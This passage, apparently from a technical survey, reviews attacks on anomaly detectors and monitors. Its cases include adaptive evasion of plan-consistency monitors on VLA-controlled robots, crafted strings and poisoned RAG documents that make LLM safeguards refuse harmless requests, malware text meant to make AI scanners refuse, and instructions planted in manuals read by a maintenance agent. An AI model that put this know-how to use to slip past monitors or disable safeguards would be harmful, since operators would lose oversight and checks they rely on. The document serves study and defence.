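Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten such detectors. They concluded that the properties earlier researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not in fact intrinsic, and that many of the detectors failed even against an attacker who didn't know they were in use.

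Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general argument than the ten broken detectors, which don't prove that another will fail. He treats a detector as a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. The detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels the unaltered x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Rejecting the unaltered image counts as an error, so a detector can't score well by rejecting everything.

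Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier without the option to reject, and that this classifier is at least as robust at distance ε/2. For a received image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label it gives to that image.
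3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on x and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search in step 2 will find an image the detector accepts, because x is one and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε from x. A robust detector either rejects an image at that distance or labels it correctly, so the accepted image must have the correct label. The same reasoning covers step 1.

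Similarly, if an error-correcting code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, a decoder can correct half as many by choosing the valid message closest to the one received.

The theorem lets us check whether a detection claim is plausible. Suppose a paper reports a detector that is 90% robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This implies a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, but the best known result at the time, without extra data, was about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the state of the art, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Later attacks broke many of the 12 completely.

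### What the reduction leaves open

Robust detectors are still possible under the theorem, and its converse shows how to build one from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector accepts an image if the classifier gives the same label to every image within ε/2 of it, and rejects it otherwise. This detector is robust at ε. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench is 73.71% robust at 8/255, so it would give a detector that is 73.71% robust at 16/255. The option to reject can therefore double the distance at which a system is robust.

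The new detector raises many false alarms. It accepts an unaltered image only if the classifier gives the same label to all nearby images, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. The top-ranked classifier on RobustBench labels about 94% of unaltered images correctly, but the detector built from it would reject or mislabel about 26% of them.

Both constructions also require searching every image within some distance, which is intractable for ordinary networks, so someone might find a fast, robust detector that nobody can turn into a fast classifier. Tramèr replies that nobody currently knows how to gain robustness by using more computation on each input. The bottleneck seems to be training data, as in the theoretical result that Uesato and colleagues discuss, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. A claim that implies an excellent but slow classifier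 should therefore be about as surprising as one that implies a fast classifier. This argument would no longer hold if someone discovered how to use extra computation to gain robustness.

The theorem also doesn't apply to detectors that catch only careless attackers, because its definition of robustness covers every change within the budget. It doesn't apply to pictures of objects that the classifier has no class for, since these have no correct label to recover, or to monitors that look for patterns across many inputs.

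### Two monitors from 2026

A monitor's AUROC can depend heavily on the attack, as *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) found in simulation. The paper studied robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One of these models writes a short plan before it acts, and the monitor flags mismatches between the plan and the instruction.

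| What disturbed the robot | AUROC of the check |
|---|---|
| Crude corruption of the plan | 0.996 |
| Corruption adapted to the check | 0.493 |
| Corruption adapted more fully | 0.259 |
| Camera images altered in a single gradient step | 0.551–0.692 |
| Heavy random noise in the camera images | 0.463 |

In a live run, the crude and adapted attacks each reduced the robot's success rate by about 8 percentage points. The check flagged 98.9% of the crude attacks but only 5.5% of the adapted ones, a difference that cannot be inferred from its 6.3% false-positive rate on undisturbed runs. The adapted attack was, if anything, slightly less likely to raise an alarm than no attack at all.

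The attacks on the camera images did not need to be adapted. An altered image changes the robot's internal representation of the scene, which both the plan and the action depend on. The two therefore tend to go wrong together, and the check finds little disagreement between them. Kaakai and Raffi's rule that a monitor should share no failure mode with the system it checks would have ruled out using this design to detect attacks on the camera.

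Trinh and colleagues also combined the check with a second monitor that looks for unusual movements, setting the threshold for a false-positive rate of about 8%. The robot stopped whenever the combined monitor raised an alarm, and each stop counted as a failure. When the camera images were under attack, the robot succeeded in 49.8% of tasks without the monitor and 42.2% with it. The scoring explains part of this drop, because a stop could never raise the success rate and earned no credit for preventing an accident. Still, the drop shows that the alarms interrupted many tasks the robot would have completed.

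A badly chosen threshold made the combined monitor look much better than the text check alone. With one fixed threshold, the combined monitor seemed to improve success by 24.6 points, but at that setting the text check stopped the robot in 40% to 67% of undisturbed runs. Trinh and colleagues leave this comparison out of their main results and describe their findings as a limit on the monitors they tested, not as proof that no such monitor can work.

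The second example is *TERMon*, a hardware monitor by Sateesan and Dushku (2026). This small circuit tracks eight simple figures during each run of an image classifier, such as the average brightness of the input, the largest value in one internal layer and the classifier's confidence. It stores a normal range of each figure for each class, and raises a flag if any figure falls outside its range for the predicted class. Sateesan and Dushku set the ranges for a 1% false-positive rate and tested the monitor on a small CIFAR-10 classifier.

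| Condition | Share of inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1.03% |
| Memory faults that don't affect accuracy | 1.0–1.1% |
| Memory faults that lower accuracy by 50 points or more | 66.5–100% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 13.6% |
| Successful attacks using ten gradient steps | 16.1% |
| Successful attacks using one gradient step | 1.3% |

The memory faults were random changes to the classifier's stored weights. TERMon is good at detecting the harmful ones and rarely flags the harmless ones, which is useful where restarting a system is disruptive, as on a satellite. But it flags successful single-step attacks hardly more often than normal inputs. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but did not try to evade the monitor, so the figures for crafted inputs are probably optimistic.

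One of the eight figures measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes. By itself, it separates CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.836, yet it detects only 2.8% of the house numbers at a 1% false-positive rate. Some ordinary CIFAR-10 images are hard to classify, and the classifier spreads its probabilities as evenly on them as on house numbers. A threshold strict enough to let nearly all of those images through also lets through nearly all the house numbers.

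Repeated readings help with lasting problems. Sateesan and Dushku raise an alarm only when at least two of the last three inputs have a flag. If each input has an independent probability p of a flag, the probability of an alarm in a given group of three is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

This comes to 0.03% in normal operation and 74% for the harmful memory fault that was hardest to detect. A steady stream of house numbers would set off an alarm in about 5% of groups, so the operator would soon notice. But a single crafted input among ordinary ones would trigger the rule less than 1% of the time, even at the 16.1% rate for ten-step attacks, because one of its neighbours would also have to be falsely flagged.

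## How can crafted inputs cause false alarms, and what follows?

An attacker who can lower the anomaly scores of abnormal inputs can also raise those of normal ones to cause false alarms. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) named these two kinds of attack in *The security of machine learning*, and researchers still use their terms. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs past a detector as false negatives. An availability attack causes false positives, so that the system rejects legitimate inputs or raises too many false alarms to be usable. A virus author wants false negatives, while a dishonest merchant might want false positives, so that a security system blocks a competitor's customers as intruders.

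Most of the availability attacks that Barreno and colleagues found worked by corrupting training data. For example, a spammer can fill junk mail with ordinary words, and a filter that trains on it will start to block ordinary mail. Barreno and colleagues wrote that availability attacks on the finished detector were "not common", and suspected that there are easier ways to cause an outage without touching the training data.

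### What a few altered inputs do to the alarms

Suppose a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate checks 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are abnormal. It catches 90 anomalies and raises 999 false alarms. About 92% of its 1,089 alarms are therefore false, even though both rates look good.

An attacker now alters 1,998 of the normal inputs (2%), and 80% of these set off an alarm. That adds 1,598 false alarms to the 979 from unaltered inputs. The measured false-positive rate rises to about 2.6%, and the share of alarms that are true falls from about 8% to about 3%. The detector has not changed and still catches 90 anomalies.

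If the staff have time for only the usual 1,089 alarms and pick them at random, they will look into about 41% of the new total and find about 37 of the 90. In some systems an alarm also stops a machine or forces a hand-over to a person, so a false alarm disrupts operations as well as taking up a few minutes of staff time.

The obvious response is to raise the threshold until the false-positive rate returns to 1%. The effect on detection depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of normal, abnormal and altered inputs follow three bell curves of equal width, with centers chosen to match the rates above.

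| Stage | False alarms | False-positive rate | Anomalies caught | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 999 | 1.0% | 90 of 100 | 8% |
| Under attack, old threshold | 2,577 | 2.6% | 90 of 100 | 3% |
| Under attack, raised threshold | 999 | 1.0% | 64 of 100 | 6% |
| Attack over, raised threshold | 60 | 0.06% | 64 of 100 | 52% |

To get back to 1%, the threshold has to be high enough to exclude just over half of the altered inputs. These score nearly as high as the real anomalies, so many real anomalies are excluded too. Raising the threshold still finds more real anomalies than investigating alarms at random, which would have found 37.

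A stronger attacker could make the detector miss every anomaly. The 1,598 successful inputs are 1.6% of all normal inputs, which is more than the 1% false-alarm target. If they all score higher than any real anomaly, any threshold that meets the target will also be higher than every real anomaly's score.

The last row of the table is the most misleading. After the attack stops, the detector misses 36 anomalies instead of 10, even though its false-positive rate is far below the original level, over half its alarms are true, and overall accuracy has risen from 99.0% to 99.9%. Staff who check only the alarms will see far fewer false ones but are unlikely to notice the extra misses. An attacker who wants to get something past the detector could therefore cause false alarms for a few weeks and wait for the operator to make it less sensitive.

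### Why a guaranteed false-positive rate fails

Some detectors come with a guarantee that the false-positive rate will not exceed a chosen level. To provide it, developers usually set the threshold using a calibration set of normal inputs kept out of training. With 999 calibration inputs, they can place the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new normal input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and setting off an alarm.

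This reasoning needs no assumption about the shape of the scores, but it does need exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. An altered input breaks this condition because the attacker chose it for its high rank. The guarantee still covers the untouched inputs. If α is the promised rate and the attacker alters a share q of normal inputs, the overall false-positive rate can be as high as

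(1 − q)α + q

With α at 1% and q at 2%, the overall false-alarm rate is just under 3%. The 1% guarantee therefore applies only to inputs that nobody has selected, and the operator can't tell from it how many of those there are.

### Conformal novelty detection

A related family of methods, conformal novelty detection, promises something closer to what an operator needs. In the example above, a false-positive rate of 1% still left 92% of alarms false. These methods instead limit the false discovery rate, or FDR, which is the expected share of declared novelties that are really normal. If R is the number of inputs the method declares novel and V is the number of those that are normal,

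FDR = E[ V / max(R, 1) ]

As *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) points out, dividing by the number of declared novelties keeps the measure meaningful however large the batch is. The procedure has three steps:

1. Learn a score that is higher for inputs that look more novel, and compute it for n calibration inputs and m test inputs.
2. Give each test input a conformal p-value, (1 + the number of calibration inputs that score higher) / (n + 1). A small p-value means that few normal inputs look as strange.
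3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and declare those k inputs novel. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

With α at 0.1 and 1,000 test inputs, declaring 80 novelties requires 80 p-values of 0.008 or less. Under exchangeability, at most 10% of the declared novelties will be false on average.

Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, studied what happens when an attacker alters some of the normal test inputs but leaves the training and calibration data alone. They proved that if the attacker alters a fixed set of mₐ inputs,

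FDR after the attack ≤ α + mₐ × E[ 1 / max(R, 1) ]

where R now counts the novelties declared after the attack. The first term covers the untouched inputs, for which the old guarantee survives. The second assumes that every altered input becomes a false discovery. If 200 altered inputs help bring the total to 300 declared novelties, the bound is 0.1 + 200/300, or about 0.77.

The proof assumes an attacker who knows all the data, the true labels and the detector. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who has only the test inputs and can ask the operator which ones the detector declared novel. This attacker trains a substitute model on the answers, then crafts changes that fool it. Each test batch had 900 normal inputs and 100 novelties, the target FDR was 0.1, and the attacker altered 200 inputs. The ranges below cover two algorithms the weaker attacker used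 against AdaDetect, which learns its score partly from the test batch.

| Data | FDR before | FDR after | Estimated bound | Novelties found before | Novelties found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card fraud | 0.08 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.85 | 78% | 87–95% |
| Shuttle | 0.01 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.73 | 84% | 96–99% |
| KDD (network intrusion) | 0.04 | 0.45–0.67 | 0.69 | 88% | 93–96% |
| Mammography | 0.04 | 0.45–0.57 | 0.88 | 48% | 78–80% |

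Crafted inputs raised the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of alarms that are false, to between 0.4 and 0.7 in a detector designed to keep it at 0.1. Attackers with full knowledge did only slightly better on most datasets than those using a substitute model, and the attack still worked when the substitute was a neural network and the operator's model was a random forest. Under attack, the FDR of a second method, which learns its score from normal data alone, rose from about 0.1 to between 0.45 and 0.65. A stricter version, whose guarantee holds with high confidence for the calibration set in use, did no better. That is unsurprising, since its guarantee protects against an unlucky calibration set but not against altered test inputs.

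The detection rate went up in every row. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weaker attacker picking inputs near the boundary, some of which are real novelties. But detection also rose when the fully informed attacker altered only normal inputs, so step 3 probably contributes too. Its cut-off for p-values is αR/m, which rises as more inputs are declared novel. Going from 80 declared novelties to 280 raises the cut-off from 0.008 to 0.028, so real novelties that narrowly missed the old cut-off are now detected. An operator who tests the detector by planting known anomalies would see its detection rate rise during the attack.

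These attacks were large, altering about a fifth of the normal inputs. An attacker who altered 2% of them, as in the earlier example, would change 18 inputs. With about 110 declared novelties, the bound would be about 0.26, still well over twice the target. The weaker attacker also needs the operator to return a verdict on every test input, which a bank or a network team would not normally do for outsiders. Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training and random smoothing as defences but did not test them. They also did not study attacks on the calibration data, which would shift the p-value of every input at once. Such attacks might be possible where sensors are in exposed places.

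### Safeguards that refuse harmless requests

Language-model safeguards are detectors too. Some are separate models that label a request as safe or unsafe, and others are refusal behavior the main model learned in training. Refusing a harmless request is a false positive, which can be rare when there is no attack. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard, an open safeguard from Meta, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.8%), and two other safeguards rejected one and three.

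Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured the rate when somebody is trying to raise it. Their attacker can't touch the server but can tamper with the prompt template, the fixed text that an app adds to each request. The attacker searches for a short string, often only about 30 characters, that makes the safeguard reject whatever the user asks. These are the shares of harmless requests that the safeguards refused, over a mix of tasks:

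| Safeguard | Attacker's access | String at the end | String at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Full | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Full | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Crafted strings triggered false alarms more easily in each new version of Llama Guard. The strings need not look dangerous. When Zhang, Xiong and Mao banned a list of toxic words from the strings, the attack on Llama Guard 3 still succeeded 97.6% of the time. Short requests were the most vulnerable, perhaps because the string makes up more of the text.

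GPT-4o was much more resistant, and strings crafted against Llama Guard 3 worked on it only 0.7% of the time. Zhang, Xiong and Mao hypothesize that this is due to better reasoning. All of these models are at least two years old, and the figures don't apply to current ones.

They also tried two defences that other researchers had designed against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests. One randomly changes parts of the text, and the other adds a protective prompt optimised to counter the attack. Both made the attack less successful, but on ordinary traffic they cut the detection of unsafe prompts to below 30% and raised the false-positive rate above 10%. Installing either defence would have weakened the safeguard more than raising the threshold did in the earlier example.

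An attacker may not need access to the user's app. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents relevant to a question and passes them to a language model with the question. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted texts containing a request that the model would refuse, which led it to refuse harmless questions too. With one planted text per question, GPT-4 refused 79% of the targeted questions in one dataset and about 25% in two others. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the figures were 97%, 69% and 58%. The tests used only questions that the system could answer before the attack, so the planted texts account for these refusals. Suo and colleagues tried paraphrasing, filtering out unnatural or duplicate text, and retrieving more documents as defences, and found some of them insufficient.

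*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) had earlier shown that a single document can block answers to a particular question. Its optimised documents were easy to detect. It also found that existing measures of safety and trustworthiness don't capture resistance to this kind of jamming. A developer can test for part of the problem by adding suspicious-looking words to harmless inputs and recording how much the refusal rate rises. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) uses this increase to check whether a defence has learned to react to particular words. The test is static, so a small increase doesn't rule out a much larger one under an adaptive attack.

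A guard that reads only text misses harmful requests hidden in images. According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a guard that also reads the images catches these requests but refuses more harmless ones, which gives an attacker more ways to provoke refusals.

Some false alarms do not come from an error that a developer could correct. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes robots that stop when somebody plays a short warning such as "Watch out!" near the microphone. Stopping is the intended response, because the model has no way to distinguish the false warning from a real one. Instructions that make it ignore planted warnings also make it ignore real ones. A better classifier would not remove this tradeoff as long as real and planted warnings sound the same. The robot would need other evidence, such as a camera view of the hazard or a way to confirm who is speaking.

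### Has anyone done this outside research?

A few cases are on record, and the best documented involves malware. Many software teams now ask a language model to check packages before installing them. In June 2026, Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, described a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*. Its code began with text about weapons that had no effect on the program but was meant to make the model's safety layer refuse to read the file.

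Cohen gave the file to several models in different settings. Claude refused in every setting, and Gemini refused through its programming interface but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the file and identified the malware. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code before the safety layer deleted its answer. These results can't be used to rank the models, because this was a security vendor's own test of one file and companies often adjust their safeguards.

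The case can fall into both of Barreno and colleagues' categories. Provoking a refusal is an availability attack on the safety layer. But if the scanning software treats "no answer" as "nothing found", the malware gets through, so provoking the refusal is also an integrity attack on the scanner. Cohen mainly advises never counting a refusal as a pass and instead sending the file to another kind of check. He also suggests treating text written to manipulate the scanner as a warning sign in itself.

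Schneier on Security, in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), attributes the trick to "at least one" malware developer and, quoting an analysis, reports that conventional detection methods still work. SC Media reports that one variant of the worm affected 23 versions of packages on PyPI, a public library of Python software. This figure measures how far the malware spread, but nobody seems to have reported how many scanners it stopped.

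Other cases involve a test string that Anthropic published to make its Claude models refuse, so that developers could check how their software handles refusals. Anyone who could get the string into text that Claude was reading could make Claude stop. Frichette points out in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that if an app kept the string in the conversation history, every later request failed too. He also notes that malware had used the string, and that Anthropic had disabled it by May 2026. The owner of the website Aphyr described using the string to keep Claude from reading pages. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on an AI agent's blog, reports that somebody put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page and ended its sessions, though nobody has confirmed this.

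These people wrote or copied text that they expected a safeguard to react to, and none of them needed an optimised perturbation. All the cases involve language models reading text from strangers, so they are not evidence that anyone has used crafted perturbations to set off alarms in cameras or industrial sensors. Barreno and colleagues' explanation may still hold for those devices, since cutting a cable is easier than crafting a perturbation. For a malware author, though, a refusal is more useful than an outage, because it can hide the file without anyone noticing that a check has failed.

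Recorded cases may be an undercount, because an operator who finds a false alarm will usually blame the detector. Frichette recommends alerting on sudden rises in refusals and isolating sessions with repeated refusals. These measures would catch a string that blocks every request, but a single refusal on one malicious file would hardly change the overall refusal rate.

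## What has been measured in machines, medical devices and text detection?

Most of the tests described so far used image classifiers or language models on standard datasets. Studies of engine maintenance, insulin delivery and essay screening are closer to the problems operators face, because a wrong reading leads directly to a decision about a machine or a person. The engine and insulin studies relied mainly on simulators, while most of the text studies tested commercial products.

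### How long will an aircraft engine last?

A machine's remaining useful life is the number of operating cycles left before it fails. For an aircraft engine, one cycle is roughly one flight. Maintenance teams estimate this number from sensor readings so they can service an engine before it fails, but not much earlier than necessary. The standard test data come from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of turbofan engines wearing out.

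*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) examines a maintenance agent that relies on such estimates. A neural network reads 30 cycles of sensor data and predicts remaining life, capped at 125 cycles. Its typical error on unaltered data is 13.5 cycles. Conformal calibration adds a margin of 27.9 cycles on either side of the prediction, giving a range that should contain the true value about 90% of the time if nobody interferes. A language model then reads the estimate and the relevant manual, and orders immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action.

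The attacker can change every sensor reading by a limited amount but can't alter the network, the calibration data or the monitor. The goal is either to make a healthy engine look worn, so that the agent orders unnecessary maintenance, or to make a worn engine look healthy. A fixed attack adds the same perturbation to every window of data and shifts the predictions by 65.3 cycles on average, almost five times the typical error. An adaptive attacker knows the monitor's threshold and searches for the most damaging change that stays under it.

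Arunkumar and colleagues compared several defences on 100 simulated engines. When a monitor raises an alarm, the agent stops and a person takes over. The last two columns show the share of healthy windows in which the attack led to needless maintenance without triggering an alarm.

| Defence | Unaltered windows handed to a person | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
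| None | 0% | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Alarm when the uncertainty range is wide | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Physical rule | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

An operator going by the first two columns of figures would choose the Mahalanobis detector, which caught the fixed attack on every window and rarely raised false alarms. The adaptive attacker evaded it on every window tried. On about half of them, the undetected change was large enough to trigger maintenance, and the median shift was 54.1 cycles.

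### A rule the attacker can't change

The physical rule in the last row is that an engine's remaining life can't rise, and can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. The monitor stores the last 30 predictions it accepted, subtracts from each the number of cycles that have passed since, and takes the median as the expected value. For example, a prediction of 80 cycles made ten cycles ago now implies 70. The monitor raises an alarm if the new prediction is too far above or below the expected value, or if the prediction's uncertainty range extends too far below zero.

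An attacker can greatly change the predicted life while keeping a Mahalanobis score low, because the score is not tied to the prediction. The physical rule limits the prediction directly, but it needs some tolerance because predictions also fluctuate on unaltered data. In a version that stores only five predictions, the tolerance for a sudden fall is 18.2 cycles, so if an engine is expected to have 70 cycles left, the network could predict about 52 without causing an alarm.

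Arunkumar and colleagues first set this tolerance for the five-prediction version at a percentile of the scores on normal data. They aimed to hand over 5% of unaltered windows, but the running monitor handed over 14.0%. When the monitor rejects a prediction, it doesn't keep it in memory and compares the next ones with older values, so one false alarm can lead to more. The researchers then calibrated on whole engine histories instead of separate windows, which lowered the rate to 3.4%. This method needs at least 19 histories for a 5% target, and it limits only the average rate across engines, so the worst engine's rate can be higher.

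Comparing predictions with an engine's own history is essential. When a monitor only checked predictions against a fixed range, an attacker could, without being detected, cause needless maintenance on 52.9% of healthy windows and cancel necessary maintenance on 15.1% of windows from failing engines. With the physical rule and a memory of 30 predictions, these figures fell to 4.6% and zero.

### Slow attacks and forced hand-overs

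The 4.6% applies to an attacker who gets a single attempt against a clean history. A patient attacker can lower the prediction a little at a time, because each accepted value joins the history and lowers the next expected value. This attack succeeded on 63.8% of healthy windows, and the monitor did not stop it before the first harmful order on any engine. That is worse than the Mahalanobis detector's 50.4%, though the two figures come from different tests. The patient attacker was also idealised, able to set the prediction to any value reachable within the perturbation budget.

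Arunkumar and colleagues calculate that the attacker needs at least four windows to move a healthy engine from the cap to a maintenance order. They also tried comparing predictions with the state at the last inspection instead of recent predictions. Inspections every 25 cycles reduced the attack's success rate to 48.0%, but with inspections every 50 cycles it was 65.5%, because the old reference no longer matched the engine.

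An attacker can also trigger alarms on purpose by altering the sensor data to break the rule. This attack forced the agent to hand over 96.1% of its decisions. No engine gets the wrong treatment, but the maintenance planners have to do nearly all the work themselves. At an assumed $45 per hand-over, the average cost per decision rises to about $43, from $6.90 in normal operation, which includes some needless maintenance. The attack is at least conspicuous, and Arunkumar and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden rise in hand-overs across the fleet, but they did not test this.

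The agent is also vulnerable to instructions planted in the manuals it reads. Arunkumar and colleagues added a check that compares the agent's order with the one a fixed rule derives from the prediction. The check blocked every planted instruction to change the urgency of maintenance, but none to order the wrong part or send the wrong technician, because it doesn't examine those fields.

When the attacker altered the sensors instead, using this second check alone raised the rate of harmful orders from 54% to 88%. Without the check, the language model had sometimes requested an inspection, which happened to be safe. The check relied on the corrupted prediction and made the model change its answer to match. With both monitors in place, the rate was 12%.

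One configuration with no defence had a sensor-attack success rate of 0%. The language model gave the same answer to all 300 unaltered queries, which was to schedule an overhaul, and the scoring never counts that answer as harmful. Its decision didn't depend on the sensors, so altering them could not change it. The configuration made the wrong decision on 68% of unaltered queries, so a low attack success rate means little without a measure of how often the system decides correctly.

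Results on other data were mixed. On a harder set of simulated engines with six operating conditions, an attacker with one attempt could still get past the physical rule, causing needless maintenance on 3.8% of healthy windows and cancelling necessary maintenance on 9.9% of critical ones. On real data from a compressed-air unit in the Porto metro, needless maintenance fell from 99.8% with the fixed range to 10.4% with the physical rule. However, the rule handed over 7.5% of unaltered windows, more than the 5% target. The data contained only two failures, far too few for the calibration method.

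Attacks on the main set of engines could typically lower the network's prediction by 67.0 cycles but raise it by only 8.8. The good results on hidden failures may therefore be partly due to this particular network, and another network's predictions could be easier to raise.

The paper's description of the maintenance rule is also doubtful. As written, the rule triggers immediate maintenance only if the top of the uncertainty range is below 25 cycles. With a margin of 27.9 cycles, the prediction would have to be below zero, and the monitors would have stopped such a prediction in many of the cases counted as successful attacks. The results fit a rule that uses the bottom of the range.

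### Insulin pumps and the score that rose with noise

An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that sets the insulin dose. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and too little lets it rise. A safety monitor reads the sensor data and the controller's command, predicts whether a hazard will follow, and blocks commands that it classifies as unsafe.

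Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested such monitors on simulated patients. They ran 8,800 simulations on each of two simulators, which used different controllers. They compared a simple neural network with a recurrent one, which retains information from earlier readings.

A useful alarm must come before the hazard, so Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy with a tolerance window. Suppose the window is an hour and the monitor takes a reading every five minutes, giving twelve readings before the hazard. If the first alarm comes at the third reading, the first two count as misses and the other ten as correct detections, even if the monitor raises no further alarm. An alarm with no hazard in the following hour is a false positive. This is a sensible way to score a warning system, but most of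 the detections in the total may come from a single alarm.

They also report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Unlike accuracy, F1 does not count the many readings on which nothing is wrong and no alarm sounds.

To add medical knowledge, Zhou and colleagues wrote twelve rules about unsafe commands. One is that the controller must stop insulin when blood glucose is below 70. The training loss then becomes

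ordinary loss + w × |y − r|

where y is the monitor's output, r is 1 if any rule marks the command as unsafe and 0 otherwise, and w sets how strongly the rules influence training. These are the results on unaltered data:

| Monitor | Simulator 1, accuracy | Simulator 1, F1 | Simulator 2, accuracy | Simulator 2, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 87% | 0.73 | 61% | 0.56 |
| Simple network | 97% | 0.89 | 94% | 0.71 |
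| Simple network with rules | 98% | 0.91 | 96% | 0.82 |
| Recurrent network | 98% | 0.93 | 99% | 0.95 |
| Recurrent network with rules | 97% | 0.86 | 98% | 0.90 |

The attacker knows the monitor completely and takes one step along the gradient to alter both the sensor readings and the commands the monitor receives. In one example, a tiny change switched the monitor's verdict from unsafe, with 93.39% confidence, to safe, with 99.98% confidence. Zhou and colleagues also added random noise to the sensor readings for comparison.

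They measured the effect with robustness error, the share of readings on which the perturbation changes the monitor's classification. This resembles Uesato and colleagues' instability, but it covers only the perturbation tested. It also doesn't separate missed hazards from false alarms, which have very different consequences for a patient.

The recurrent network had the best F1 score on unaltered data in both simulators, but it was generally more sensitive to perturbations than the simple network. In the first simulator, random noise reduced the recurrent network's F1 score by 36.8% and the simple network's by 9.1%. Adding the medical rules reduced robustness error by up to 54.2% on average under crafted perturbations and by up to 22.2% under noise.

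The rules made both networks more robust, and they also made the simple network more accurate. But the recurrent network's F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.86 in one simulator and from 0.95 to 0.90 in the other, so Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the rules improve robustness without sacrificing accuracy holds only for the simple network. An operator who compared the two recurrent versions on unaltered data would pick the one without the rules, which is easier to attack.

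Random sensor noise also produced a misleading improvement in the second simulator, where the simple network's F1 score rose as the noise increased. The noise triggered many new alarms, some of which happened to come before real hazards, so recall improved from a low starting point while precision fell.

Attacks were less effective when the attacker could only query the monitor and had to craft perturbations against a substitute network. The recurrent network's robustness error stayed below 0.23, about half its level under the direct attack, and very few of the other monitors' outputs changed.

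These results are preliminary because the attack took only a single step and ignored any other checks on the sensor data, and the patients were simulated. Noise affected only the sensors, while the crafted perturbations also altered the commands, so part of the difference in results may come from changing more inputs. The study doesn't report results for attacks on the glucose readings alone, which would be more useful for a pump whose commands are harder to reach than its sensor.

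### Can a detector recognise AI-written text?

Schools, publishers and employers use detectors to judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A false positive can lead to a wrongful accusation, so companies that sell detectors emphasise their low false-positive rates.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all written before 2022. Three recent language models wrote 297 passages from short prompts, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. They wrote another 297 after reading five passages by a particular author and being told to imitate that author's style.

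| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 | 29 of 99 |

The detectors missed at most 0.7% of plain AI text but about 13% of the imitations on average. Pangram missed almost half of the scientific imitations written by Gemini, though there were only 33. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* rightly concludes from the table that a low false-alarm rate on human writing reveals little about how many AI texts a detector misses.

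In style imitation, the language model writes a new passage instead of making small changes to an original, so the 13% can't be compared with an error rate at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Nobody optimised the imitations against the detectors, either. The test measured how often one easy way of prompting a model defeats the detectors, and it did not include paraphrasing tools or editing by hand.

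### Text disguised on purpose

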